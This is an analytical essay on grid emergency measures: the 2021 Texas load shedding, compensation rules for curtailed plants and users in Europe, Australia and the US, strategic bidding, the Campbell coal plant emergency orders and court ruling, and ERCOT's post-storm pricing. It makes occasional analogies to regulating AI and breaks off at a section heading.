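Just after midnight on 15 February, power plants in Texas were failing faster than ERCOT could replace them. According to FERC and NERC's reconstruction, ERCOT declared level 1 at 12:15 a.m. and called on 847 megawatts of reductions from businesses that had agreed to cut back within half an hour. At 1:07 it declared level 2. Soon afterwards it instructed industrial users to switch off, which reduced demand by 423 megawatts and brought frequency back to normal for a few minutes. At 1:20 it declared level 3 and ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts of firm load.

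That first cut brought frequency back to 60 hertz by 1:26. Then more than 1,500 megawatts of generation failed or ran down in about ten minutes. At 1:45 the operators ordered another 1,000 megawatts of outages, which was too little. By 1:49 five more generators had tripped or run down to zero. The operators ordered a further 3,000 megawatts of outages at 1:50, but a minute later frequency fell below 59.4 hertz and the plants' nine-minute timers started.

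Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 hertz, at 1:54, just above the setting for the first automatic stage. Some relays disconnected 276 megawatts, but most didn't act. The operators ordered another 3,500 megawatts of outages at 1:55. Frequency climbed back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below it, with a little over four and a half minutes left on the timers. A final order at 2:00 brought the total to 10,500 megawatts. By 2:30 the grid was stable enough that ERCOT had ordered the first reconnections.

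The operators had prevented a collapse, but an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days. The ordered cuts grew to 20,000 megawatts, much more than utilities had planned for. After setting aside critical circuits and the quarter of demand reserved for automatic relays, utilities had too few circuits left to rotate the outages. Some had to use relay circuits for the ordered cuts, which weakened the automatic protection while the grid was still in danger. Households that expected a short interruption went without heating for days.

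Utilities also cut power to some of the equipment that supplied gas to power plants, which reduced the fuel available to the plants that Texas needed to end the shortage. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed weren't protected as critical users. Sites had to apply for that status, and the state's application form said that it didn't apply to "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. FERC and NERC couldn't determine how much gas was lost to these cuts, because freezing equipment and storm damage stopped production at the same time. The mistaken disconnections made the crisis worse but didn't cause it, because freezing and fuel problems at the power plants had started before the first forced outage.

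The causes of death during the storm included hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions made worse by the cold. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. During the crisis, state regulators ordered ERCOT to set power prices at the maximum the rules allowed, which led to years of litigation.

Neighbouring operators faced the same cold but had better connections to other grids. The central US operators MISO and SPP together imported up to nearly 13,000 megawatts from states farther east. At their worst points, SPP shed 2,718 megawatts and MISO shed 700 because of power shortages, each for hours instead of days. But when crowded transmission lines forced MISO to curtail SPP's supply on 16 February, SPP had to cut power to its own users within the hour.

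### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

In Britain in August 2019, relays disconnected customers, and the emergency was over in minutes. After a lightning strike just before 5 p.m., the Hornsea offshore wind farm and the Little Barford gas plant lost output, and many small generators disconnected. Frequency then fell so fast that it set off protective relays on more small generators, according to Networks' *What can we learn from August 9th?*. Within 80 seconds of the strike, the automatic scheme had begun disconnecting about 1.1 million customers.

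On August 9th 2019, the frequency of Britain's 50-hertz grid fell to 48.8 hertz, the trigger for forced disconnection. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (MacIver, 2021) notes that the disconnection scheme had last operated eleven years earlier. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* says that frequency was close to normal again within ten minutes, and that the operator reported local companies had reconnected everyone by 6:30 p.m.

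This quick and largely successful response still exposed gaps in the planning. Networks' *Blackout report highlights need for review of security of supply standards* reports that the relays cut off Newcastle airport, while Ipswich hospital lost power because its own protection equipment operated. The operator called for a review of the sites connected to the scheme. Around London, some trains' protection systems also behaved unexpectedly, according to National Grid ESO, and rail services took much longer to recover than the grid. Protecting essential services therefore requires both keeping their circuits connected and ensuring that their own equipment can tolerate the disturbance.

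### What makes the sequence work

Numerical thresholds let an operator act without first arguing over whether the situation is serious enough, and let investigators check the decision afterwards. But they work only if the readings are right. ERCOT discovered after the 2021 storm that some companies hadn't promptly updated the reserve figures for their plants. Thresholds also need revising as the grid changes. In November 2023 ERCOT raised the trigger for level 1 from 2,300 to 2,500 megawatts and for level 2 from 1,750 to 2,000. Click2Houston's *ERCOT updates minimum operating reserves for emergency conditions ahead of winter months* (2023) reported that ERCOT's chief operating officer cited the changing mix of power plants. Nobody has an equally simple reading for the danger posed by an AI model, so thresholds may be the hardest part of the grid's practice to copy.

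Practice matters because most operators will seldom have to order real forced outages. Before the 2021 storm, MISO rehearsed load-shedding instructions with local operators every month, and SPP held a yearly drill and tested its communications every quarter. ERCOT cancelled its load-shedding drills for the winter of 2020–21 because of the pandemic. Utilities had also never planned for a cut anywhere near 20,000 megawatts, so the cancellation alone does not explain why they failed to rotate outages. Drills help most when they include a case severe enough to make the plan fail. Texas now requires at least one load-shedding drill each summer and each winter, and a 2021 state law required regulators to write rules for identifying critical gas sites. NERC has also revised its emergency standard, EOP-011. Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, lists the new requirements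 for manual shedding plans as in force since October 2024 and those for automatic schemes as taking effect in April 2027.

Starting with the least harmful measures often makes the worst ones unnecessary. Texas Public Radio (2023) reported that ERCOT reached level 2 on the evening of 6 September 2023, and that the alert expired at 9 p.m. with conditions back to normal. ERCOT has ordered forced outages only four times, in 1989, 2006, 2011 and 2021. But if an operator insisted on trying every mild measure first, the grid could collapse before the results were clear. ERCOT's procedure lets operators go straight to level 3 if frequency falls below 59.8 hertz, and requires them to below 59.5.

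The procedure also covers how power is restored. Utilities must reconnect all firm load before ERCOT releases the industrial users it called on, so the people who never agreed to an interruption get their power back first. ERCOT then ends the utilities' programmes, and finally stops emergency imports and releases the extra plants. Operators have to restore demand in steps, because reconnecting too much at once would pull frequency down again. After a total blackout, they have to begin with a few plants that can start without outside power. They use these to energise lines and restart other plants, and reconnect users gradually as supply grows.

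Texas avoided that, but its return to normal was still slow. ERCOT ordered utilities to reconnect the last of the firm load just before midnight on 17 February. Some users stayed without power because of storm damage or because crews had to reconnect them by hand. ERCOT kept an alert active for almost 35 more hours and returned to normal operations at 10:35 a.m. on 19 February.

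## Who pays when a plant or user is cut back

When ERCOT switched off industrial users early on 15 February 2021, it was already paying them for the right to interrupt their supply. It had no such agreement with the households that lost power minutes later, and no standing scheme compensated them. Most grids have similar arrangements. Operators usually compensate the owners of plants they turn up or down. Users who have agreed to cut back get a cheaper tariff, a fee for being available or a payment for each event. Users disconnected as a last resort usually get nothing.

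The payment rules also affect how well the orders work. An owner who loses money by obeying will look for grounds to refuse, and one who profits from an order may try to create the need for one.

### What an order costs a plant owner

Suppose an operator shuts off a 200-megawatt plant for five hours while the market price is $60 per megawatt-hour. The plant would have produced 1,000 megawatt-hours and sold them for $60,000. The owner loses that revenue, minus any costs saved by not running. A gas plant that saves $35 of fuel per megawatt-hour loses $25,000. A wind farm has no fuel to save, so it loses the full $60,000.

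When the operator cuts back a plant to relieve an overloaded line, it also has to increase output from a plant on the other side of that line. The second plant was probably idle because it costs more to run than the market price would cover. If it costs $90 per megawatt-hour to run and the market price is $60, its owner needs another $30,000 to break even on 1,000 megawatt-hours.

In general, for an energy volume E, a market price P and a running cost C per megawatt-hour:

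- a plant turned down needs E × (P − C);
- a plant turned up needs E × (C − P), on top of what it earns from selling its output.

A grid operator can easily look up the market price, but only a plant's owner knows its running cost well. National rules differ mostly in how they deal with this gap in the operator's knowledge.

### The European and German formulas

Article 13 of Regulation (EU) 2019/943, the EU's main law on electricity markets, makes payment the norm for redispatch. In the original 2019 text on EUR-Lex, operators must normally choose the plants, storage and flexible users they redispatch through a market, and must pay them. They may impose a change without a market only if:

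- no market alternative is available;
- they have already used all the market offers;
- too few suppliers are in the right place to compete;
- the bottleneck is so regular and predictable that owners would bid strategically and make it worse. In this case the country must also have a plan to deal with the congestion or keep a minimum of capacity open for cross-border trade.

Operators still have to pay when they impose a change. They must pay at least the extra operating cost that the order caused or the net revenue the plant would have earned on the day-ahead market, whichever is higher. If the higher amount alone would be unjustifiably low or high, the operator combines the two amounts. Net revenue includes any subsidy that depends on output. If the wind farm in the example also received $20 of support per megawatt-hour, its minimum payment would rise from $60,000 to $80,000.

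Producers get no such payment if they accepted a connection agreement without guaranteed delivery. They took on the risk of curtailment when they signed, often because a guaranteed connection would have taken years longer.

Under Section 13a of Germany's Energy Industry Act (*Gesetz über die Elektrizitäts- und Gasversorgung*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2005), compensation is appropriate if it leaves the plant's owner economically no better or worse off than without the order. The owner can claim the necessary costs of changing output, a share of the plant's loss of value, and the cost of getting an idle plant ready or postponing planned maintenance. The owner can also claim lost earning opportunities, but only the amount by which they exceed the first two items. Owners of renewable plants and of plants that produce both heat and power can claim the income they lost, plus any extra expenses.

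Under the Act, compensation for loss of value depends on the plant's book value, its remaining life, and the ratio of the hours it ran under orders to the hours its owner planned when deciding to invest. For example, a plant with a book value of €60 million and ten years left loses €6 million of value a year. If its owner planned to run it for 3,000 hours a year, that is €2,000 for each planned hour, so a five-hour order would add about €10,000 to the claim. The owner can't claim costs it would have had anyway, such as keeping the plant ready or interest on the capital tied up in it.

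German operators also compensate partly in electricity. When they turn a plant down, they supply the missing energy to the company responsible for balancing the plant's sales, so those sales can still go ahead. The gas plant in the example would keep its $60,000 but would have to hand over the $35,000 it saved on fuel. It would end up with $25,000, the same amount it would have made by running.

If a grid operator needs a plant that its owner wanted to mothball, section 13c allows a payment for keeping the plant available and for the costs of restoring it to working order. For some plants that both generate electricity and heat buildings, the grid operator can sign a contract of at least five years and pay for electric heating equipment, so that it can turn down the plant's generation without leaving the buildings cold.

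The duty to pay ends at the compulsory stage of section 13, where subsection 5 excludes liability for financial loss. A gas plant might therefore receive $25,000 for a cut of 1,000 megawatt-hours on one day and nothing for the same cut on another. Because the compulsory stage is cheaper for grid operators, the law has to stop them from moving to it too early. They must use the paid measures first, tell the affected companies and the regulator their reasons without delay, and prove those reasons on request. The energy industry association BDEW's guide to the latest amendments to the Act (2026) lists a change to the redispatch rules in section 14 but none to sections 13 or 13a.

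### Australia's 90th-percentile price

Australia starts from past prices instead of each plant's costs. Clause 3.15.7(c) of the National Electricity Rules sets the payment at the 90th percentile of the region's spot prices over the previous 12 months. A plant that AEMO directs to produce receives this price for each megawatt-hour instead of the current spot price. According to AEMO's *Participant Guide to Compensation Claims in the NEM* (2022), the owner receives the money four weeks after the billing period without having to claim it.

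The formula is quick, but it can set the payment below or above the plant's real costs. If the 90th percentile is $75 per megawatt-hour, the plant that costs $90 per megawatt-hour to run gets $75,000 for its 1,000 megawatt-hours, which is $15,000 less than it spent. If the percentile is $120, the plant gets $120,000, which is $30,000 more than it spent. The percentile can also be lower than the spot price that day, in which case the owner initially receives less than it would have earned without the direction.

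Owners can claim more if their unrecovered direct costs exceed A$5,000. They have 15 business days to itemise the claim and support it with invoices, contracts or accounts. Fuel is often the hardest cost to prove, because a company may have bought its gas under several contracts, taken some from storage and resold part of it. An independent expert must assess any claim of A$20,000 or more.

The scheme had its hardest test in June 2022, when extreme conditions led AEMO to suspend the whole market. Three sets of compensation rules then applied, sometimes to the same plant: one for directions, one for market suspension and one for periods when a price cap was in force. Some claims went to AEMO and others to the AEMC, the commission that makes the market's rules. The consultancy Synergies (2022), acting as independent expert, issued its final determination on one group of fuel, start-up and other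 claims on 28 December. AEMO's deadlines for settling those claims were in January 2023.

AEMO's *Rule change proposal to align the compensation frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that most directed companies now claim more compensation than the formula gives them. AEMO also saw a risk that directed plants would receive more than plants that ran voluntarily during a market suspension, which could tempt owners to wait for a direction. It agreed with an earlier AEMC finding that uncertainty about compensation had reduced the generation available in June 2022. Poor compensation rules can therefore worsen the shortages that lead to directions.

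In July 2026 the AEMC proposed a different formula in *Improving Compensation Frameworks*. The payment would be the average price that plants of the same type in the same region had received over the past 12 months, weighted by how much they sold at each price. If gas plants in a region sold 100 megawatt-hours at $80 each and 300 at $120 each, the weighted average would be $110. Hours when the price was $20 and the gas plants stayed off would not affect this average, but they do lower the 90th percentile.

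AEMO had asked for an additional amount to cover fixed costs. A plant that runs for a single hour at low output has very few megawatt-hours over which to recover its full start-up cost, and an average price does not reflect this. The AEMC left the adjustment out of its draft, so owners of plants directed to run briefly may still have to file claims.

The draft would also let owners claim opportunity costs, the income they give up by following an order, under all three sets of rules. If AEMO directs a battery to discharge in the afternoon, its owner can't sell the same energy at the evening peak. Opportunity costs are easy to exaggerate, since they depend on what the owner would otherwise have done, and the draft would send every claim for them to an independent expert. It would also reject AEMO's plan to charge claimants for assessing their claims, on the ground that companies that obeyed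 a direction shouldn't bear that cost. The AEMC (2026) still listed the rule change as open in September. AEMC's *Draft National Electricity Amendment (Improving compensation frameworks) Rule 2026* (2026) would phase in the changes, the last in October 2028.

A direction to one plant also changes what others earn. If AEMO orders a gas plant to run, a cheaper plant may have to produce less. Clause 3.12.2 of AEMC's *National Electricity Rules* (2020) returns these companies to the financial position they would have been in without the intervention. A company that lost income receives compensation, and one that gained has to repay the extra income.

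### Just and reasonable terms in the United States

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act has no formula for compensation. If the companies can't agree on terms, the government can set a just and reasonable amount, to be paid "to or by" any of them. The Department of Energy's rules encourage companies to use existing approved rates first, and under those rules price disputes go to FERC.

So the owner of the $90 plant could ask for the $30,000 shortfall plus start-up and maintenance costs, and FERC would decide which of these were reasonable. Reviewing costs case by case suits an unpredictable emergency better than a fixed price would, because some orders require a plant to run for a few hours and others require a temporary power line, and no single formula could cover both. But neither the owner nor whoever ends up paying knows the amount in advance. This uncertainty matters more for orders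 that the government renews repeatedly, as it did with the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, than for a two-day heat wave.

### Users who agreed and users who did not

Large users who accept interruptions usually receive most of their money in advance. Suppose a factory offers to switch off 10 megawatts at short notice and earns $5 per megawatt for each of the 8,000 hours a year it is available. It earns $400,000 even if it is never interrupted. If the operator interrupts it twice that year for four hours each time, the factory gives up 80 megawatt-hours and in effect receives $5,000 for each. That is far above the market price, but the operator is paying for something like insurance. A factory paid only when interrupted might go years without any payment, and would have little reason to maintain the equipment or train the staff it needs to switch off at short notice.

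Payment per event works better for frequent, mild reductions, and a cheaper tariff is simpler for both sides. Users always choose whether to take part and can set a price that reflects the harm an interruption would do them. German transmission operators must buy this flexibility through open tenders on a shared website, so a smelter that can pause cheaply can underbid a chemical works that can't.

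Users have no such choice in forced load shedding, and compensating all of them would be extremely expensive. Economists measure the harm with the value of lost load, an estimate of what users would pay to avoid losing a megawatt-hour. Article 11 of the EU regulation requires a country to estimate this value if it needs one to set a reliability standard, and to update the estimate at least every five years. If the estimate were $10,000 per megawatt-hour, going without 1,000 megawatt-hours would cost users $10 million, although the same electricity would have sold for $60,000. No system operator could have covered the losses from the 2021 outages in Texas.

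There is also a safety argument for limiting liability. An operator may have seconds to decide whether to disconnect a city district, and fear of being sued could make that person hesitate. Germany's exclusion of liability reduces that risk. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most claims for damages. Grid operators also have little money of their own, so any compensation would eventually come from electricity bills, and users would largely be funding their own compensation.

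This last argument is weaker when the cuts fall unevenly, as they did in Texas. A small charge on everyone who stayed connected could have funded some compensation for those who were cut off, without exposing the operator to lawsuits. Immunity also gives the operator and the utilities less financial reason to prevent the next emergency, so regulators have to make up for it with standards, inspections and penalties.

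### The annual bill in Germany and Great Britain

German operators' measures to manage the grid cost about €1.4 billion in 2017, based on the sum of the three paid categories in an overview by Stiftung Umweltenergierecht. Measures in a fourth category were not compensated. By 2024, managing congestion cost a little under €3 billion, according to the federal network regulator. Much of Germany's wind power is in the north and many of its large industrial users are in the south, with too few lines between them, so operators regularly pay wind farms in the north to stop and other plants farther south to start. They recover the money through network charges, which households and businesses pay.

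Great Britain has a similar problem between windy Scotland and the more populous south of England. NESO spent about £2.7 billion on balancing the grid in the year to March 2025, more than half of it because lines were full. It collects this money through a balancing charge on electricity suppliers, who pass it on to their customers.

Both countries could curtail less by building more lines, but that also costs money. The EU regulation lets network planners accept redispatch of up to 5 per cent of the yearly output of the renewable plants directly connected to their grid if they can show that this is cheaper than expanding the network. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem estimates, according to the energy company Drax, that planned investment could reduce constraint costs by £4 billion in 2030 alone. Neither calculation would be possible if operators could curtail plants for free, because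 the plants' owners would then bear the cost and it would not appear in the network's accounts.

Australia divides its much smaller bill for directions differently. AEMO charges market participants according to how much energy they send out and consume, so a generator can help pay for its own compensation. Tilt Renewables, a wind and solar company, wanted consumers alone to pay for directions that add generating capacity during a shortage, since consumers benefit from the added capacity. The AEMC rejected the change in its 2026 draft because such directions are rare and defining them would create more work than the change justified.

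### How owners can profit from a bottleneck

Suppose a gas plant sits behind a line that is full nearly every windy day. Its owner sells 100 megawatt-hours at the national price of $50 per megawatt-hour, knowing that the grid operator will probably have to turn the plant down. In markets like Britain's, the owner is still paid the $5,000 for the sale, and it names a price at which it will buy back the energy it won't produce. If that price is $10 per megawatt-hour, the owner pays back $1,000 and keeps $4,000 without generating any of the energy it sold.

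Some payment is justified, since the owner would have made a profit by running the plant. With a fuel cost of $35, that profit would have been $1,500. An owner that wanted only to be no worse off would have bought the energy back for $35, the fuel cost it saves by not running.

| | Plant runs | Stands down, buys back at $35 | Stands down, buys back at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of 100 MWh at $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
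| Fuel | −$3,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Buying back the energy | 0 | −$3,500 | −$1,000 |
| Owner keeps | $1,500 | $1,500 | $4,000 |

Other users pay the extra $2,500. The operator still has to replace the 100 megawatt-hours with power from the far side of the bottleneck, perhaps at $70 per megawatt-hour. After subtracting what the plant pays in the buy-back, the operator's net cost is $3,500 if the owner bids $35 and $6,000 if the owner bids $10.

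The game can also make the bottleneck worse. A plant with running costs of $60 would normally stay off when the price is $50. If its owner is sure that the operator will turn it down, the owner can sell 100 megawatt-hours anyway, buy them back at $10 and make the same $4,000. The operator then has to remove another 100 megawatt-hours of planned output from the full line. If the owner guesses wrong, the plant has to produce at a loss, so the trick pays only where congestion is easy to predict. The EU's exception for "regular and predictable" bottlenecks addresses this case.

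Germany avoids the bidding by ordering plants to change output and paying their costs. *Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2019/943* deleted the exception for strategic bidding when Britain adapted the EU regulation for its own law. In Britain, NESO continues to buy reductions through bids, and Ofgem polices the prices.

Its main tool is the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition, which bars generators from gaining an excessive benefit when the operator has to turn them down because a line is full. According to Power Technology's *Ofgem calls for electricity generator to pay £23.6m fine*, Ofgem found in 2023 that the generator EPSHB had breached the condition between 2019 and 2021 by submitting excessive bids when its output had to fall. Consumers paid the extra cost through their bills. Earlier that year, Drax Pumped Storage had paid £6.12 million and SSE Generation had faced a penalty of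 £9.78 million for licence breaches.

### Remedies and their limits

Penalties of this size should discourage the worst bids, but they come years after the conduct. Ofgem also has to show what a fair bid would have been, which requires examining the generator's costs in detail. A cap on bids works immediately. When a plant faces little local competition, several American markets compare its offer with an estimate of its costs and automatically replace the offer if it is too high.

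A cap can do damage if it is too low. In June 2022, a period of high wholesale prices in Australia triggered an automatic cap of A$300 per megawatt-hour. Fuel was so expensive that some plants would have lost money at that price, so their owners withdrew them from the market. AEMO had to direct plants to run and soon suspended the market. Owners could claim compensation for costs above the cap, but they couldn't be certain how much they would get or when.

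Operators that pay audited costs, as in Germany, remove most of the gain from strategic bids. But they need reliable information about every plant, and owners may overstate whatever is hardest to check. Cost-based payment also works poorly for users, because a factory's loss from an interrupted production run is harder to verify than the amount of gas a power plant burned. The loss depends on the factory's orders, its stocks and how quickly it can catch up.

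Paying users to reduce consumption is also difficult because nobody can meter electricity that a user didn't consume. Operators measure the reduction against a baseline, which is an estimate of what the user would otherwise have consumed, often based on recent similar days. A factory that normally draws 20 megawatts can raise its consumption to 30 on the days used to set the baseline. When the operator calls for a reduction, the factory returns to its normal 20 megawatts and is paid for a cut of 10.

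Something close to this happened in Maine. The Rumford Paper Company normally generated much of its own electricity, but FERC's investigators concluded that it held back its generators while New England's grid operator was measuring its baseline. The mill bought more power from the grid during those days, and later appeared to cut its consumption just by running its generators as usual. In 2013 it agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return about $2.8 million. Operators can make such schemes harder by measuring for longer or without notice, and by checking baselines against earlier years. The same problem would arise if a government paid AI companies for inference they had to forgo, since the companies would have the best data on what demand would have been.

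Local prices would remove much of the opportunity for generators. If the market paid the plant behind the full line only $10, the value of more power at that spot, its owner couldn't sell at $50 and then collect the difference. Large American markets price electricity this way. Britain has kept a single national price. The UK government's *Reformed National Pricing (RNP) Delivery Plan* relies partly on new lines to reduce constraint costs, with up to £70 billion of investment in the transmission network over five years. Until enough of those lines are in service, owners can still predict many bottlenecks, and Ofgem will have to keep checking their bids.

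## How grid emergency powers have been misused and restrained

Officials can also misuse emergency powers or use them badly. The Department of Energy kept a Michigan coal plant open more than a year past its approved closing date by renewing a 90-day emergency order, and a federal court ruled that it had exceeded its authority. In Texas, ERCOT kept the wholesale electricity price at its maximum for about 33 hours after it stopped disconnecting users. In both cases the criticism came too late to change much. The Michigan plant is still open, and Texas never corrected the prices.

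### The Campbell coal plant

Consumers Energy, a private utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell plant in West Olive, Michigan, on 31 May 2025. The plant could produce about 1,500 megawatts, but it was more than 60 years old, and the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to replace its output, according to Klass and Owen. Michigan's Public Service Commission and the regional grid operator, MISO, had both approved the closure. Eight days before the planned date, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay open under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. The company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices.

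That order lasted 90 days, and Wright has followed it with six more. The latest came on 13 November 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Opponents had to ask the department to reconsider before they could sue, and could go to court if it didn't act within 30 days. The table shows their challenge alongside the orders.

| Order | Issued | What happened in the dispute before the next order |
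|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 May 2025 | Opponents ask the department to reconsider in June; Michigan goes to court on 24 July |
| 2 | 20 August 2025 | The department answers the objections to order 1 on 8 September |
| 3 | November 2025 | The department answers the objections to order 2 on 21 January 2026 |
| 4 | 17 February 2026 | The department files its court brief on 17 March; the judges hear the case on 15 May |
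| 5 | 19 May 2026 | Michigan asks the department to suspend order 5 |
| 6 | August 2026 | The court cancels order 1 on 11 September; the department asks for a rehearing |
| 7 | 13 November 2026 | The court refuses a rehearing in December |

### Whether there was an emergency

The Department of Energy defended the first order by citing recent plant closures and NERC's warning that the region faced an elevated risk of shortages that summer. It later told the court that the law left the finding of an emergency to the Secretary's discretion and that the emergency need not be imminent, Utility Dive reported. At the hearing, its lawyer said the Secretary was "not required to wait for a blackout to happen", according to Inside Climate News.

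This argument has some force. A utility can't quickly reopen a coal plant after its staff have left and its fuel contracts have ended, so if the region was going to need Campbell in a July heat wave, someone had to stop the closure in May. Demand is also growing. The Department of Energy defended another of its orders by citing the needs of factories and AI data centres and how quickly old plants were closing.

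Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations replied that nobody responsible for the region's supply had asked for help. Public Citizen's *Request for Rehearing of Order No. 202-25-3* (2025) notes that the company, MISO and the state commission had all found that the plant could close without a significant risk to reliability. The department's own 1981 rules support this objection. They let a utility seek help during an unexpected shortage, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the department as saying that the utility "must solve long-term problems itself".

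The opponents also argued that the orders could make future shortages more likely. MISO holds auctions for future generating capacity, and high auction prices encourage companies to build. A lawyer for the environmental groups told the court that keeping up to 1,560 megawatts on the grid indefinitely could distort the auctions and crowd out other investment, Utility Dive reported. Companies also can't plan a replacement with confidence if the old plant's closing date moves every 90 days.

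The plants' later output doesn't support the department's case. Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*, found that two of the six plants ordered to delay retirement in 2025 produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026, which included Winter Storm Fern, and that another had since gone offline for repairs. An idle plant can still be useful as a reserve, but only if it can start.

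### The cost of keeping Campbell open

Consumers Energy had planned the closure as part of a strategy to save its customers $600 million through 2040. Even so, it joined the court case on the department's side to protect its right to recover the cost of the orders from electricity users. An owner that expects to recover its costs has little reason to fight an order, even one it thinks is pointless. The users who will pay usually don't get a say before an order takes effect.

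Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Challenge to the Latest Illegal Extension of J.H. Campbell Coal Plant* put it at nearly $30 million for the first five weeks. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Issues a Third Sham Emergency Order* cites the company's estimate of more than $80 million up to 30 September 2025, or over $615,000 a day. According to Walton, by November 2026 the company said it had spent more than $300 million, which works out at about $550,000 a day.

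Yet in May 2026 the company's lawyer told the court that the net cost so far was $43 million, while the challengers' estimates were much higher, Canary Media reported. Part of the difference is probably that the net figure subtracts the plant's income from selling electricity. But $43 million is also well below the figure the company had given for the first four months alone, so the estimates can't all be measuring the same thing. Anyone designing a compensation scheme would want to settle in advance which costs and income count.

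Who should pay is also in dispute, and FERC has to decide how to allocate the costs. Earthjustice says households in 11 states, from eastern Montana to Michigan, are set to share them. Klass and Owen describe continuing litigation over whether the company's own customers should pay everything, and whether anyone should have incurred the costs at all.

### How the court defined an emergency

A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled unanimously against the department on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Pillard wrote that section 202(c) covers only a danger of "substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply" that requires immediate action. The department itself must also need to act because the states can't or won't deal with the problem.

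The judges based this reading partly on the order of the statute's subsections. Section 202(a) helps utilities and states voluntarily plan their supplies together. Section 202(b) allows FERC to compel a connection or a sale of electricity, but only when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) comes after both and allows the department to act without a request, so the court took it to be close to a last resort. The judges also relied on the fact that, for almost a century, states have decided which plants open and close within their borders. If the department could choose plants whenever it foresaw a shortage, it could bypass that process.

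The opinion allows the department to act before an outage begins, but only if the risk requires action now, so neither side got everything it wanted on imminence. On that wording, a shortage expected in two months could qualify if only an order today would prevent it, but a general concern about supply over the next few years would not, because the states have time to respond.

The court also made alternatives part of the definition of an emergency, rejecting the department's argument that it had no duty to weigh them. Under the ruling, the department may step in only when states, utilities and regional operators are "unable or unwilling to respond". Michigan's regulators and MISO had spent years examining the closure and had approved the new sources of supply.

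The judges decided the best reading of the statute themselves, as the Supreme Court has required since 2024, when it ended deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They didn't have to prove the department's forecasts wrong, because even the circumstances described in its order didn't justify using the power. A court can make that judgment without modeling the Midwestern grid itself. It would have a harder time with an order that described an immediate danger and relied on disputed technical evidence, which is perhaps the more likely case with AI.

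During the hearing, Pillard had asked what would stop the statute from giving an energy secretary "carte blanche" to intervene anywhere in the country. The department's lawyer answered that an order needs substantial evidence in proportion to its scope, but admitted that the limits were hard to state because the statute is open-ended. The court returned to this concern in its ruling, warning that the department's view of an emergency "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

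### What the department did next

The court cancelled only the first of the six orders Wright had issued by then. That order had expired almost 13 months earlier. The company said it would keep complying with the current order while it reviewed the ruling, so the plant kept burning coal (House, 2026, *Court strikes Trump order that forced Michigan coal plant to stay open*).

In October the department asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Cedar News' *Energy Department Asks Full Court to Rehear Michigan Coal Case* (2026). A coalition led by West Virginia supported the request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", as summarised in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Wright issued the seventh Campbell order before the court answered. The court refused the request in December, according to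 the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026). The department can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The Department of Energy has also continued to use the power elsewhere. After the September ruling, it updated two of its announcements, *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating* (2026) and *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026). It has also used the power to keep a coal plant in the Northwest open. The ruling gives opponents of these orders a strong precedent, but they still have to challenge them, and the department can try to describe a more urgent danger each time.

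### The $9,000 price in Texas

Nobody seriously disputes that ERCOT had to disconnect users during the 2021 emergency in Texas, but people do dispute what it charged for electricity afterwards.

ERCOT's pricing software normally raises the wholesale price as spare capacity runs out. But it doesn't count disconnected users as demand, so on 15 February the price at times fell to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour while millions of people had no power. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the forced outages, which in practice meant holding them at the $9,000 cap. The high price was meant to encourage plants to run and large users to switch off.

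Late on 17 February ERCOT ordered utilities to reconnect the last of the users they had cut off, but it kept the price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour until 9 a.m. on 19 February. A retailer that had to buy 100 megawatts on the wholesale market throughout those 33 hours would have paid $29.7 million, compared with less than $200,000 at an ordinary price of $60.

Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of the Texas market, argued in early March that the reason for the $9,000 price had ended with the forced outages. It estimated that the delay in lowering the price had added $16 billion to the market's costs. Correcting the prices would have moved much less money than that, because many companies were both buying and selling, or had fixed their prices by contract. ERCOT's managers defended the delay as deliberate. The grid was still fragile, and they feared that a sudden fall in price would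 lead factories to resume using power before enough power plants had recovered.

That was a reasonable fear, but ERCOT had other ways to keep factories off and plants on, including the direct instructions it had used all week. The monitor recommended correcting the prices. The commission refused, partly because companies had acted on those prices and a correction would have moved losses to other firms in ways that were hard to predict. The Texas Senate passed a bill requiring a correction, but the House didn't take it up.

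Some companies couldn't pay. Brazos Electric, a large power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy on 1 March 2021 after ERCOT billed it roughly $2 billion for the storm. The legislature later authorised bonds to cover some of the market's costs from those few days, which Texans will be paying off for decades.

Luminant, a power company, challenged the commission's pricing orders in court. A state appeals court ruled in 2023 that the commission had exceeded its powers, reasoning that Texas law requires it to rely on competition as far as feasible and that a price set by order leaves no room for competition. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant*. It held that the law allowed the commission to set a price when the grid was close to collapse, and that the commission had substantially followed the procedure for emergency rules.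 Because the case was about the commission's power to issue the orders, it didn't settle whether ERCOT should have let the price fall 33 hours sooner.

### Who answers for an operator's mistakes

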